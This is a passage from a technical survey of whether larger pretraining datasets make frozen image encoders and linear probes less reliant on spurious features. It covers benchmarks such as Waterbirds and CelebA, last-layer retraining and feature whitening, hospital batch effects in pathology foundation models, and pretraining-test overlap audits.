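An encoder with perfect features for both shape and colour would thus score 53.3%. The probe on CLIP ViT-L scored 52.5%. In the third test, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so any training method that simply maximises accuracy on those labels should use colour.

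The in-distribution score has a similar explanation. A classifier that followed colour separately in each environment would be right 90%, 80% and 90% of the time, since it could learn the reversed pattern in the last environment. The average is 86.7%, almost exactly the baseline's 86.6%.

Colored MNIST can show whether an encoder discards colour, but not whether better pretraining makes a probe prefer shape when shape is at least as informative. An encoder that discards colour could score 75%, but a probe on its features could not use colour to judge whether fruit is ripe. The tasks of Warstadt and colleagues were better suited to testing this kind of preference because both features predicted the training labels equally well.

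The CelebA task may have a similar limit. The baseline was only 71.8% accurate when the hat gave no information in training, which is low for recognising beards and could be because many labels were wrong. All the probes scored between 53.6% and 55.8%, close to the 53.3% expected on Colored MNIST. The CLIP encoders that did better on the other tests scored slightly lower here, perhaps because they also made hats easier to detect.

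Changing the training procedure made a much larger difference. The paper's own method trains a network to predict which environment an image comes from, given the image and its label. Since the environments differ only in how colour relates to the label, the network must learn to represent colour. The method then builds balanced batches by pairing each training image with one that has a similar representation but the opposite label, such as a red 1 with a red 0, so that colour no longer predicts the label.

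The method raised average accuracy on Colored MNIST to 71.2%, and accuracy in the hardest environment from 10.0% to 69.7%. Part of the gain came from balancing the validation data used to select a model, which on its own raised accuracy in that environment to 30.7%. The method also needs a label for the environment each training image came from, which an ordinary probe doesn't use.

### New visual styles and planted correlations

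Chen and colleagues found that a Swin-B encoder pretrained on a larger dataset had less correlation shift in its features. Their experiments and the probe experiments involve different sources of correlation shift, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

Chen and colleagues use datasets including PACS and Office-Home, which have no measured correlation shift. An encoder can still create correlation shift in its features by confusing classes across styles. If it gives sketches of horses the same features as photographs of dogs, those features go with the label "horse" in sketches and "dog" in photographs. An encoder that separates horses from dogs in every style avoids this problem, and a larger or more varied pretraining dataset could plausibly help it do so.

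In Colored MNIST, the correlation shift comes from the data, and better recognition can reduce it only slightly. Features that record only colour have an $F_{\mathrm{cor}}$ of 0.80 between the environment where colour matches the label for 90% of the images and the one where it matches for 10%. Adding a perfect shape feature lowers this to 0.65, and the noisy labels prevent it from falling further unless the encoder loses information about colour.

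A larger pretraining dataset could therefore reduce correlation shift on PACS by making classes easier to recognise across styles, even if a probe on the same encoder still relied on colour in Colored MNIST. So lower correlation shift on DomainBed is weak evidence that a probe would avoid learning a spurious correlation from its own training data.

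## Tests of frozen encoders on groups that break a spurious correlation

Waterbirds, Spawrious and the CelebA hair-colour task are more informative than Colored MNIST, which shows little about whether a better encoder makes a probe rely on the object. In those three tasks, the object determines the label, so a probe with good enough features could classify images without using the misleading cue. Frozen encoders' scores on these tests differ greatly, but their ranking does not follow the size of their pretraining datasets. The scores also depend heavily on how the probe is fitted, since balancing its training data can raise worst-group accuracy by tens of percentage points with the same features.

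### The datasets and their groups

Waterbirds images combine birds from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 species, with land or water backgrounds from a collection of scenes (described in Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The table also lists the groups of the CelebA hair-colour task.

| Waterbirds group | Training images | CelebA group | Training images |
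|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,486 | Woman, not blond | 71,629 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | Man, not blond | 66,874 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | Blond woman | 22,880 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,069 | Blond man | 1,387 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the Waterbirds training images right. In the test set, each kind of bird appears about equally often on both backgrounds, so the same classifier would get about half the images right, and its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

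CelebA also has a class imbalance. Only 15% of the training images show blond people, and fewer than 1% show blond men. A probe that misclassifies blond men may be relying on gender, or it may predict blond hair too rarely overall.

Spawrious contains four breeds of dog in four environments. The training set pairs bulldogs with forest, corgis with desert, dachshunds with mountains and labradors with snow. The test set has the same environments but puts each breed in a different one, so a probe that classified by background would get every test image wrong.

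### Probes on encoders with different pretraining data

In *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025) trained linear probes on four frozen image transformers, all ViT-B size. The table also includes their results for identifying the 200 bird species in CUB and the 120 dog breeds in Stanford Dogs.

| Encoder | Pretraining images | ImageNet | CUB | Waterbirds | Stanford Dogs | Spawrious |
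|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v3 | 1.28 million | 76.5% | 43.7% | 74.3% | 72.3% | 35.8% |
| EVA-02 | About 14 million | 81.7% | 84.0% | 90.4% | 82.6% | 50.1% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 83.0% | 90.2% | 95.5% | 88.6% | 78.1% |
| CLIP | 400 million | 78.7% | 77.5% | 86.0% | 76.9% | 50.4% |

The Waterbirds figures are overall test accuracies, not worst-group accuracies, and they make the probes look better than they are. About 78% of the test images show landbirds, so always answering "landbird" would beat the MoCo-v3 probe. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of about 84% for DINOv2 with an ordinary probe.

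CLIP has the largest pretraining dataset but comes third on Waterbirds and far behind DINOv2 on Spawrious. The encoders rank in the same order on Waterbirds as on CUB, and in nearly the same order on Spawrious as on Stanford Dogs. This suggests that a probe relies less on the background when the encoder represents the animals accurately, as in the earlier example of encoders A and B. Accuracy on general image recognition predicts these results less well, since the four encoders differ by at most 7 points on ImageNet but by up to 42 on Spawrious.

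These encoders differ in more than dataset size. The EVA-02 figure is for its standard base-size version, which learned to reproduce the features of another encoder that was pretrained on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs. The ViT-B version of DINOv2 learned from a much larger DINOv2 network.

In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) compared CLIP with SigLIP 2, a newer image-text encoder pretrained on about 10 billion images. They used the usual version of Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, and a version where it matches in all of them. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

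| Adaptation | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| Linear probe, 95% correlation | 61.6% | 67.4% |
| Linear probe, 100% correlation | 24.5% | 21.9% |

SigLIP 2 outperformed CLIP only when the probe's training data included counterexamples, by about 6 points. Its training objective also differs from CLIP's, so the larger dataset may not explain the gain. Without counterexamples, the probe has the same problem as Uselis and colleagues' networks, which were trained on data that paired each colour with only one shape.

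Zero-shot classification avoids the correlation in the Waterbirds training set, but its worst-group accuracy was lower than that of the probes trained with 95% correlation. The pretraining data may link birds to their habitats, or the class names may match the images poorly.

The best encoder also depends on the spurious feature. In Octadion and colleagues' study, DINOv2 was the best of four encoders on Waterbirds with an ordinary probe, but its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 20%. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on each task scored 51% on Waterbirds and 42% on CelebA.

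### ImageNet-1K compared with ImageNet-21K

Ghosal and colleagues found a large benefit from more pretraining data, but they fully fine-tuned their models instead of freezing the encoders. They compared pretraining on ImageNet-1K (1.3 million images) with pretraining on ImageNet-21K (12.8 million), using three versions of BiT, a family of large convolutional networks, and three image transformers.

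| Network | Worst-group accuracy, ImageNet-1K | Worst-group accuracy, ImageNet-21K | Average accuracy, 1K → 21K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, ResNet-50 | 63.5% | 75.1% | 86.3% → 92.1% |
| BiT, ResNet-101 | 64.9% | 77.5% | 87.3% → 94.1% |
| BiT, ResNet-50, three times as wide | 60.3% | 80.5% | 87.0% → 94.9% |
| Transformer, tiny | 41.8% | 71.7% | 83.4% → 89.5% |
| Transformer, small | 46.7% | 85.5% | 84.5% → 96.3% |
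| Transformer, base | 44.6% | 89.3% | 85.9% → 96.8% |

The BiT results are better evidence than the transformer results, because the two sets of transformers also differed in data augmentation during pretraining. Worst-group accuracy rose by 12 to 20 points for the BiT networks, much more than average accuracy. But ImageNet-21K also has many more classes, including more kinds of bird, so the number of images may not be the main cause of the gain.

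Ghosal and colleagues also placed each bird on both a land and a water background and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. Among birds the model classified correctly, the share with unchanged predictions rose with the larger pretraining dataset, from 77.8% to 92.9% for the widest BiT network and from 71.9% to 93.9% for the base transformer. The larger dataset therefore made predictions depend less on the background, rather than only improving bird recognition overall.

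The benefit still depended on training examples that break the spurious correlation. When Ghosal and colleagues removed 90% of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, the worst-group accuracy of a BiT network pretrained on ImageNet-21K fell to nearly random. The small transformer's accuracy fell less, but it still fell, much as it did for Tu and colleagues' language models.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) found similarly mixed results when it tested ImageNet classifiers on photographs that contain a spurious feature but not the object associated with it. Models trained on ImageNet-21K, including those later fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, predicted the missing object less often, but classes such as flagpole and bookshop remained strongly affected.

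### Retraining only the last layer

A probe can fail on a group because the encoder doesn't represent the object well, or because the probe puts too much weight on the background. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) offers a way to tell these apart. Its method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), keeps the encoder fixed and fits a new linear classifier on data in which the spurious correlation is absent:

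1. Take labelled images that were not used to train the encoder, and sort them into groups by label and spurious feature.
2. Draw the same number of images from every group, so that the background no longer predicts the label.
3. Fit a linear classifier to the frozen features of these images.
4. Repeat with several random draws and average the classifiers.

If worst-group accuracy rises, the frozen features already contained the information that the old classifier had failed to use.

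Octadion and colleagues recently tested four encoders with DFR and several related methods, including one that trains the last layer with extra weight on whichever group currently has the highest loss. The table gives each encoder's highest worst-group accuracy.

| Frozen encoder | Pretraining data | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, then trained on the task | ImageNet | 81.2% | 85.1% |
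| ViT-B/16, supervised | ImageNet | 87.7% | 87.4% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 142 million images | 94.9% | 84.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million image-text pairs | 83.8% | 90.5% |

Worst-group accuracy was much higher than with an ordinary probe. On CelebA, it rose from 20% to 85% with DINOv2's features and from 26% to 87% with the supervised transformer's. On Waterbirds, it rose from 51% to 81% with ResNet-50's features and from about 84% to 95% with DINOv2's. Zaazou and Thomas found a similar effect for DFR on Waterbirds, where CLIP reached 91.3% and SigLIP 2 reached 92.2%.

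Much of the failure therefore lies in the classifier and its training data. Octadion and colleagues could still predict the spurious feature (background or gender) from the frozen features, with an AUROC between 0.945 and 0.999. A probe can thus do well on the rare groups even when the encoder retains the misleading information.

These results also show that we can't predict accuracy on the rare groups from correlation shift alone. DFR leaves the encoder unchanged, so $F_{\mathrm{cor}}$ between the original training data and the test data stays the same, but the new classifier can be far more accurate on those groups.

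The remaining differences between encoders are harder to explain. After rebalancing, CLIP was best on CelebA but only third on Waterbirds, behind a transformer pretrained on far fewer images. The CLIP version tested here divides images into larger patches than the other transformers do, which may make small details harder to recognise. Experimental details also matter, since Zaazou and Thomas's result for a CLIP encoder with smaller patches, pretrained on different data, was 7.5 points higher than Octadion and colleagues'.

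Rebalancing removes the spurious correlation, but it also changes how common each class is. On CelebA, part of the gain may come from the probe predicting blond hair more often. A control that balanced only the two hair-colour classes would help separate these effects.

DFR needs group labels and examples of every group, so it can't be used when the spurious correlation in the available data is perfect. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that the retrained classifier can remain susceptible to spurious correlations even when its worst-group accuracy improves. A high score after rebalancing shows that the object features are useful, but the probe may still use the background.

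### Whitening the features

A probe may rely on the background simply because the background features vary more. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why this happens and test a correction that needs no group labels.

Their argument starts with a probe that can separate all its training images. With little or no regularisation, its weights approach the direction of the max-margin classifier, which solves

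$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,w^\top x_i \ge 1 \text{ for every image } i,$$

where $x_i$ is a centred feature vector and $y_i$ is 1 or −1. The classifier has the smallest weights that still put every image on the correct side with a margin of at least 1.

Suppose the shape feature is 1 or −1 and the background feature is 5 or −5. Reaching a margin of 1 takes a weight of 1 on shape (squared size 1) but only 0.2 on background (squared size 0.04). The background points to the wrong label for counterexamples, but if there are enough other features, the probe can fit those few images using random details that identify them. It then classifies all the training images correctly while relying mostly on the background for new ones.

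Whitening rotates and rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and all have the same variance. If $\lambda_k$ is the original variance in direction $k$ and $v_k$ is the probe's weight after rescaling, the quantity that training minimises changes as follows:

$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k} \quad \longrightarrow \quad \sum_k v_k^2.$$

The original sum penalises directions with high variance less, and whitening removes this difference. The same reasoning applies to ordinary regularised probes, because their penalty on large weights contains the same sum.

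Holstege and colleagues also prove a result for simulated data with a shape feature, a background feature and many noise features. In one setting, the background matches the label in 90% of training examples and has five times the scale of the shape feature. With more noise features than examples, their formula gives a weight of about 0.97 on shape and 0.02 on background in the limit of large datasets, once both are expressed on the same scale. The result does not depend on the background feature's scale before whitening.

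The main image experiments used an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 that was fully fine-tuned on each task, then frozen before a probe was trained on its features. Whitening the features raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points compared with leaving them unprocessed, and by 23.6 points compared with standardisation, which gives each feature the same variance but leaves the features correlated. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA, but it made no significant difference on MNLI, a sentence-pair task in which negation words were the spurious feature.

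Results were mostly similar with a transformer pretrained with the self-supervised method DINO, though it too was fine-tuned on each task before the probe was trained. The gains could be smaller with an encoder not trained on the biased data. Whitening also improved DFR on Waterbirds, so the two methods seem to correct partly different problems.

The method depends on the spurious feature having high variance. If the useful feature varies more, removing its advantage could hurt performance, which may be why negation words were unaffected. Whitening can also amplify noise when the number of features is close to the number of training images. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting the variance estimates.

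Whitening is an invertible transformation of the features, so it does not change their correlation shift. A larger pretraining dataset could likewise help a probe by making object features vary more relative to background features, even if the features contained the same information. None of these experiments tests this.

### Natural backgrounds and randomised ones

Composite images may exaggerate or miss the correlations in ordinary photographs. The 2024 study *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* addressed this with CounterAnimal, a dataset of natural photographs. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it covers 45 kinds of animal from the nature-observation site iNaturalist and separates photographs with common backgrounds from those with uncommon ones, such as polar bears on grass.

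CLIP models were less accurate on CounterAnimal's photographs with uncommon backgrounds, but the cause is disputed. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds can't fully explain the gaps. Natural photographs with unusual backgrounds may also differ in the animal's pose, size or visibility. Waterbirds avoids this problem by pasting birds onto chosen scenes. The gap on CounterAnimal is therefore a less direct measure of correlation shift than it appears.

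CLIP models with larger networks seem to confuse objects with their usual context less often. *From What to How* (2025) found that they were consistently better at distinguishing images of a class from images that contain only features associated with it, but this result doesn't show whether larger datasets have the same effect.

Zaazou and Thomas tested how encoders combine objects and backgrounds. They added the features of an object alone to those of a background alone, and measured the cosine similarity between this sum and the features of the composite image. A score of 1 means the two point in the same direction. Over 300,000 composites, the average score was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for DINOv2, all with ViT-B encoders. They suggest that image-text encoders make background errors because the background remains a strong separate component of their features. However,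 a separate component should also be easier for a probe to ignore if the probe's training data contain enough counterexamples, which fits the high accuracy of CLIP and SigLIP 2 after DFR.

They used this structure to train encoders that ignore backgrounds. They placed each object on many random backgrounds and averaged the features, which largely cancelled the differences between backgrounds. They then updated the encoder so that its features for an object on any background were close to that object's average. After freezing the encoder, they trained an ordinary linear probe on Waterbirds with a perfect spurious correlation.

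Worst-group accuracy rose from 24.5% to 91.8% for CLIP and from 21.9% to 92.7% for SigLIP 2. Training CLIP on the same composites with ordinary class labels gave only 71.4%, so the training objective mattered as well as the images. The composites came from the same collections of birds and scenes as Waterbirds, which probably made the test easier. But the method also improved worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points on two pairs of birds from CounterAnimal, where the probe's training data again had a perfect correlation.

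The extra training needed few distinct objects. With 50 segmented birds, each shown on at least 16 backgrounds, CLIP's performance stayed within 3% of the result with about 5,000 birds. The encoder became worse at recognising backgrounds, which would matter for other tasks. For this kind of correlation, a small dataset with deliberately varied backgrounds achieved what pretraining on billions of ordinary web images had not.

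## Observations of frozen encoders across hospitals

Pathology offers a practical test of whether larger pretraining datasets make frozen features more stable. Laboratories cut tissue into thin slices, then stain and scan them. Developers usually divide each scanned slide into small images called patches, compute features from the patches with a frozen encoder, and train a classifier on those features. The encoders' pretraining datasets vary widely in size, with about 6,000 slides for Phikon and 3.1 million for Virchow2.

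Encoders pretrained on more slides tend to be less sensitive to which hospital a slide came from, but there are large exceptions. Correcting an encoder after pretraining has often made more difference than doubling the number of pretraining slides.

### How a hospital becomes a spurious feature

Hospitals use different stains, scanners and ways of preparing tissue, so their slides look different. Suppose a cancer centre supplies most of the tumour patches in a training set and a general hospital supplies most of the normal ones. The cancer centre's stain then predicts "tumour", just as grass predicts "animal" in the earlier example. A probe that relies on the stain will make errors when that stain appears with a different mix of tumour and normal patches.

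In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested nine encoders for batch effects. Linear probes on the frozen features distinguished two Dutch hospitals almost perfectly. For most encoders, they also identified which of five sources a lung cancer patch came from with over 90% accuracy.

The team then trained probes to separate tumour patches from normal ones, using four training sets of 30,000 patches. Each set had equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, and half its patches came from each hospital. In the first set, half of each hospital's patches showed tumours. In the others, the share of tumours at hospital A rose to 67%, 83% and 100%, and the share at hospital B fell by the same amount. Every probe was tested on the same set of normal patches from A and tumour patches from B.

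Accuracy was above 90% with the first training set but below the 50% expected from guessing with the last, which contained no counterexamples. Accuracy also dropped significantly with the third set, which is more realistic because a sixth of its patches broke the pattern.

If $\mathbf{z}$ is the hospital, correlation shift between training and test data is 0.5 for the first training set and 1 for the last. Probes trained on the first set did well despite the shift because hospital and label were independent in that set.

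Two newer encoders, Virchow and UNI, kept slightly more accuracy than older ones on the second and third sets, although the hospital was generally easier to predict from the features of newer encoders. Better tissue features may have made information about the hospital less useful to the probe, as with encoders A and B in the earlier example.

The hospital also accounts for much of the variation in the features. For UNI and Phikon, the hospital could be predicted almost as well from the ten directions of greatest variance as from all the features. A probe might therefore rely more on the hospital than on equally useful tissue features, according to Holstege and colleagues' argument about variance.

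### The robustness index

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced a measure that needs no trained classifier. For each patch $i$, they find the $k$ patches with the most similar features, with $k = 50$. The robustness index compares how many of these neighbours share the patch's cancer type $y$ with how many share its hospital $c$:

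$$R_k = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(y_j = y_i)}{\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(c_j = c_i)}.$$

Suppose a breast cancer patch has 28 neighbours with the same cancer type and hospital, 12 with only the same hospital, 6 with only the same cancer type and 4 with neither. It contributes 34 same-cancer neighbours to the numerator and 40 same-hospital neighbours to the denominator, a ratio of 0.85. A value below 1 means that the hospital shapes the neighbourhood more than the cancer type does.

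On 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres, the ten encoders scored from 0.74 for Phikon-v2 to 1.2 for Virchow2, the only one above 1. Linear classifiers on their features predicted the cancer type with 69% to 83% accuracy and the medical centre with 93% to 99%. When a nearest-neighbour classifier on Phikon-v2's features chose the wrong cancer type, the neighbours that led to the error came from the same centre as the misclassified patch more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

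Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended this work to 20 encoders, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, and found weaknesses in every encoder. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of them work, reports that the hospital could be identified from the encoders' features with 88% to 98% accuracy.

Their benchmark, PathoROB, uses a revised index that ignores neighbours sharing both properties or neither:

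$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{\text{same class, other hospital}}{\text{same class, other hospital} + \text{other class, same hospital}}.$$

The patch in the example would score 6/(6 + 12), or 0.33. The revised index runs from 0 to 1, so its values are not comparable with those of the original index. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports scores between 0.463 and 0.877 for the 20 encoders.

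The revised index can leave out most of the data. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) tested 20 encoders on PathoROB's data. On Camelyon, which contains lymph-node patches from two hospitals, only 10% to 46% of patches had any neighbour that counted towards the index. Different encoders' scores therefore depended on different patches.

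Grisi and colleagues instead compare distances. For each patch, let $d_{\mathrm{SO}}$ be the mean distance to the five nearest patches of the same class from another hospital, and $d_{\mathrm{OS}}$ the mean distance to the five nearest of another class from the same hospital. The score is

$$\frac{d_{\mathrm{OS}} - d_{\mathrm{SO}}}{d_{\mathrm{OS}} + d_{\mathrm{SO}}}.$$

The highest median score that any encoder reached on Camelyon was 0.2, the score given by distances of 0.3 and 0.2. Thirteen of the 20 encoders had a positive median, but even for these the hospital dominated in the worst tenth of patches.

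Grisi and colleagues trained linear probes on data with increasing correlation between hospital and label, then tested them on balanced data. Encoders with higher median scores lost less of their accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets. These rank correlations were weaker, from 0.64 to 0.85, at hospitals absent from the probe's training data.

### Robustness and the number of slides

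Ebbert and Della Corte report that the PathoROB team found a correlation of 0.692 between pretraining dataset size and robustness. This is the clearest sign in pathology that larger datasets go with more stable features. The relation is weaker among the 20 encoders that Grisi and colleagues list, whose slide counts and Camelyon indices have a rank correlation of only about 0.36. The correlation rises to about 0.47 if the slide count for H0-mini, a small encoder trained to imitate the larger H-optimus-0, also includes the slides used to train H-optimus-0.

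There are large exceptions. Hibou-L was pretrained on over a million slides and has an index of 0.013 on Camelyon, while CONCH, pretrained on about 21,000 slides plus image-text pairs, has an index of 0.662. DINOv2, which was pretrained on natural images, scored 0.561, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology encoders. However, it was the least accurate at telling tumours from normal tissue, so its stability did not make it the best choice.

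Successive encoders from the same developers allow closer comparisons. In the table, the original index comes from de Jong and colleagues, and the revised index comes from Grisi and colleagues' results on Camelyon.

| Older → newer encoder | Pretraining slides | Parameters | Original index | Revised index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon → Phikon-v2 | 6,000 → 58,000 | 86 → 307 million | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.009 → 0.019 |
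| UNI → UNI2-h | 100,000 → 350,000 | 307 → 681 million | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.108 → 0.515 |
| H-optimus-0 → H-optimus-1 | 500,000 → over 1 million | 1.1 billion for both | Not reported for both | 0.659 → 0.664 |
| Virchow → Virchow2 | 1.5 → 3.1 million | 632 million for both | 0.93 → 1.20 | 0.751 → 0.806 |

Virchow and Virchow2 seem to be the best comparison because their networks are the same size, though Virchow2's pretraining data are also more varied. The supplement to *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* reports a Shannon entropy, which is higher for a more varied mix, of 3.31 for Virchow's pretraining dataset and 3.97 for Virchow2's. The paper concludes that diversity matters more than volume. Virchow2's developers also changed the random image alterations used in pretraining to suit pathology, which could itself make the features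 less sensitive to stain.

The number of patients or hospitals doesn't explain the ranking any better. Prov-GigaPath's slides came from 30,000 patients at 28 cancer centres, according to the survey *A new era in computational pathology*, but its Camelyon index is 0.375. H-optimus-1's slides came from more than 800,000 patients, according to its developer, Bioptimus, and its index is 0.664. Both encoders have 1.1 billion parameters. *Atlas 2* (2026) reports that its encoder, pretrained on 5.5 million slides from only three institutions, was the most robust of those it compared.

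These observations show that more slides don't always make features more robust. As with public image encoders, they can't show how much of the overall correlation is due to dataset size. Even in an experiment that varied only the number of slides, researchers would have to choose whether to add slides from the same hospitals or from new ones, and only slides from new hospitals would include the same diseases under other stains and scanners.

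### Training at one hospital and testing at another

A probe can fail at a new hospital even if it has learned no link between hospital and label. When all the training slides come from one hospital, their stain is much the same, so it can't help predict the label. The new hospital's stain is mainly an unfamiliar input, which makes the test closer to diversity shift than to correlation shift.

*Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (Gustafsson and Rantalainen, 2024) tests frozen encoders on biopsies from Radboud in the Netherlands and Karolinska in Sweden. Gustafsson and Rantalainen trained a small network to combine the patch features and grade each biopsy. They measured agreement with the correct grades using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. With UNI's features, kappa was 0.888 when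 training and test data came from both hospitals, but 0.247 when the network was trained on Radboud biopsies and tested on Karolinska biopsies. They have since updated the paper with newer encoders.

Every encoder performed substantially worse at the new hospital. This was partly because the two hospitals had different proportions of each grade, but a large drop remained when Gustafsson and Rantalainen balanced the grades. Virchow2, UNI2-h and H-optimus-1 each had at least double the pretraining slides of the developer's previous encoder, but their gains at the new hospital were modest and inconsistent.

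The downstream training data mattered more. Adding Radboud slides to the training set improved results at Radboud but not at Karolinska. Replacing a small share of them with Karolinska slides brought performance at Karolinska close to that of a network trained only on Karolinska slides. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found greater robustness in controlled tests, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

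A high robustness index did not guarantee good transfer between the two hospitals. CONCH, which has a fairly high index on Camelyon, was among the weakest encoders in several cross-hospital tests. The index measures whether hospital or tissue dominates an encoder's features for patches from known hospitals, which may not predict how the encoder handles a new stain.

Frozen features can also transfer poorly between slides from the same hospital. Ebbert and Della Corte classified prostate patches from nine Radboud slides using their nearest neighbours in feature space. Accuracy was 20 to 27 points lower when the neighbours had to come from other slides. Under that restriction, Virchow2 reached 47.2% and Virchow reached 50.8%, although Virchow2 was pretrained on twice as many slides. HistoEncoder, a much smaller encoder pretrained on prostate tissue, did best with 59.7%. With only nine slides,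 small differences between encoders may be due to chance.

*A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (2025) introduces TANGERINE, an encoder for chest CT scans. When the training and test scans came from different collections, a small network on its frozen features had the second-highest AUROC of the methods compared. Full fine-tuning generally did better, particularly for detecting cancer. In *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025), linear probes on the new encoder, CheXFound, beat probes on several other encoders across five datasets. These comparisons measure accuracy on each dataset, so they don't show how much accuracy a probe would lose at a new hospital.

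### Corrections after pretraining

The simplest correction, stain normalisation, adjusts the colours of each patch to match a reference. In Kömen and colleagues' 2024 experiment, it improved accuracy when hospital and label were strongly correlated, but not enough to exceed chance when the correlation was perfect. For most encoders, linear probes still identified the hospital with over 97% accuracy on the two-hospital data. The later PathoROB study combined stain normalisation with a correction of the features themselves. According to Kömen and colleagues, such corrections considerably reduced the risk of diagnostic errors but did not eliminate it.

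In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten encoders without diagnostic labels to make their features less sensitive to stains and scanners. They then froze the encoders again for testing, and the average PathoROB robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87.

| Encoder | Pretraining slides | Index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|---|
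| Phikon | 6,000 | 0.476 | 0.630 |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 0.759 | 0.924 |
| Phikon-v2 | 58,000 | 0.469 | 0.806 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.622 | 0.885 |
| UNI2-h | 350,000 | 0.757 | 0.908 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.858 | 0.918 |

After fine-tuning, Midnight-12k had a higher robustness index than Virchow2, which was pretrained on about 250 times as many slides. A model pretrained on a small dataset can therefore score high on this measure, although Phikon still scored much lower. Fine-tuning also raised the index on slides from the Camelyon hospitals, which were not in the fine-tuning data. For Phikon-v2, the index on Camelyon alone rose from 0.019 to 0.702.

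The features also remained useful for other tasks. Linear-probe accuracy on patch datasets changed by about one percentage point or less for most encoders, and average scores on 63 slide-level tasks rose for all ten. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also reports gains in both.

Filiot and colleagues did not test whether a classifier trained at one hospital loses less accuracy at another, and a higher index may not be enough to reduce that loss. H0-mini's developers designed it to be more robust than H-optimus-0, and it has a higher index on Camelyon, but Gustafsson and Rantalainen found no clear advantage for it when they trained on Radboud data and tested on Karolinska data.

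## Audits of overlap between pretraining data and out-of-distribution tests

In the tests across hospitals, a hospital counts as new if the probe was not trained on its slides, although the encoder's pretraining data may include similar slides. Tests on drawings and paintings have the same problem. A larger web dataset is more likely to contain sketches, or even copies of the test images. An encoder with more pretraining data may therefore do better on such a test because it was trained on the same or similar images, even if its features are no more stable in general.

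Audits partly support this explanation. Copies of test images account for very little of the accuracy of web-trained models, and very similar images account for a few percentage points. But when researchers removed all drawings and paintings from the pretraining data, accuracy on such images fell by about half. These experiments tested zero-shot or fine-tuned models, so they provide only indirect evidence about linear probes.

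### Copies, lookalikes and familiar styles

If a test image is a pencil sketch of a dog, the pretraining data may contain that same sketch, other sketches of dogs, or only sketches of other things. For language models, *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) similarly distinguishes between exact copies of test examples, examples with the same meaning, and examples from roughly the same distribution as the test.

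Copied test images are the easiest kind of overlap to find. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's pretraining data for images from 35 test datasets. They found none for nine datasets, and the median overlap was 2.2%. The highest was 21.5%, for Country211, where it raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) objects that this analysis assumes the copied images are otherwise like the rest of the test set. It also argues that accuracy on tests such as ImageNet-Sketch benefits from similar images in the pretraining data, which a search for copies would miss.

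*Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) also found few copies, with only 15 of 25,417 test images appearing in three web datasets. Removing those images changed average accuracy at matching images to captions by at most 0.02 points.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) counted how many images in the usual ImageNet variants have near-copies in LAION-400M. They found near-copies for 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, 1% of those in ImageNet-R and none of those in ObjectNet. Even if every near-copy turned an error into a correct answer, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch would rise by only about 3 percentage points, less than a tenth of CLIP's advantage over ImageNet-trained models on that test.

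### Removing the images most like the test images

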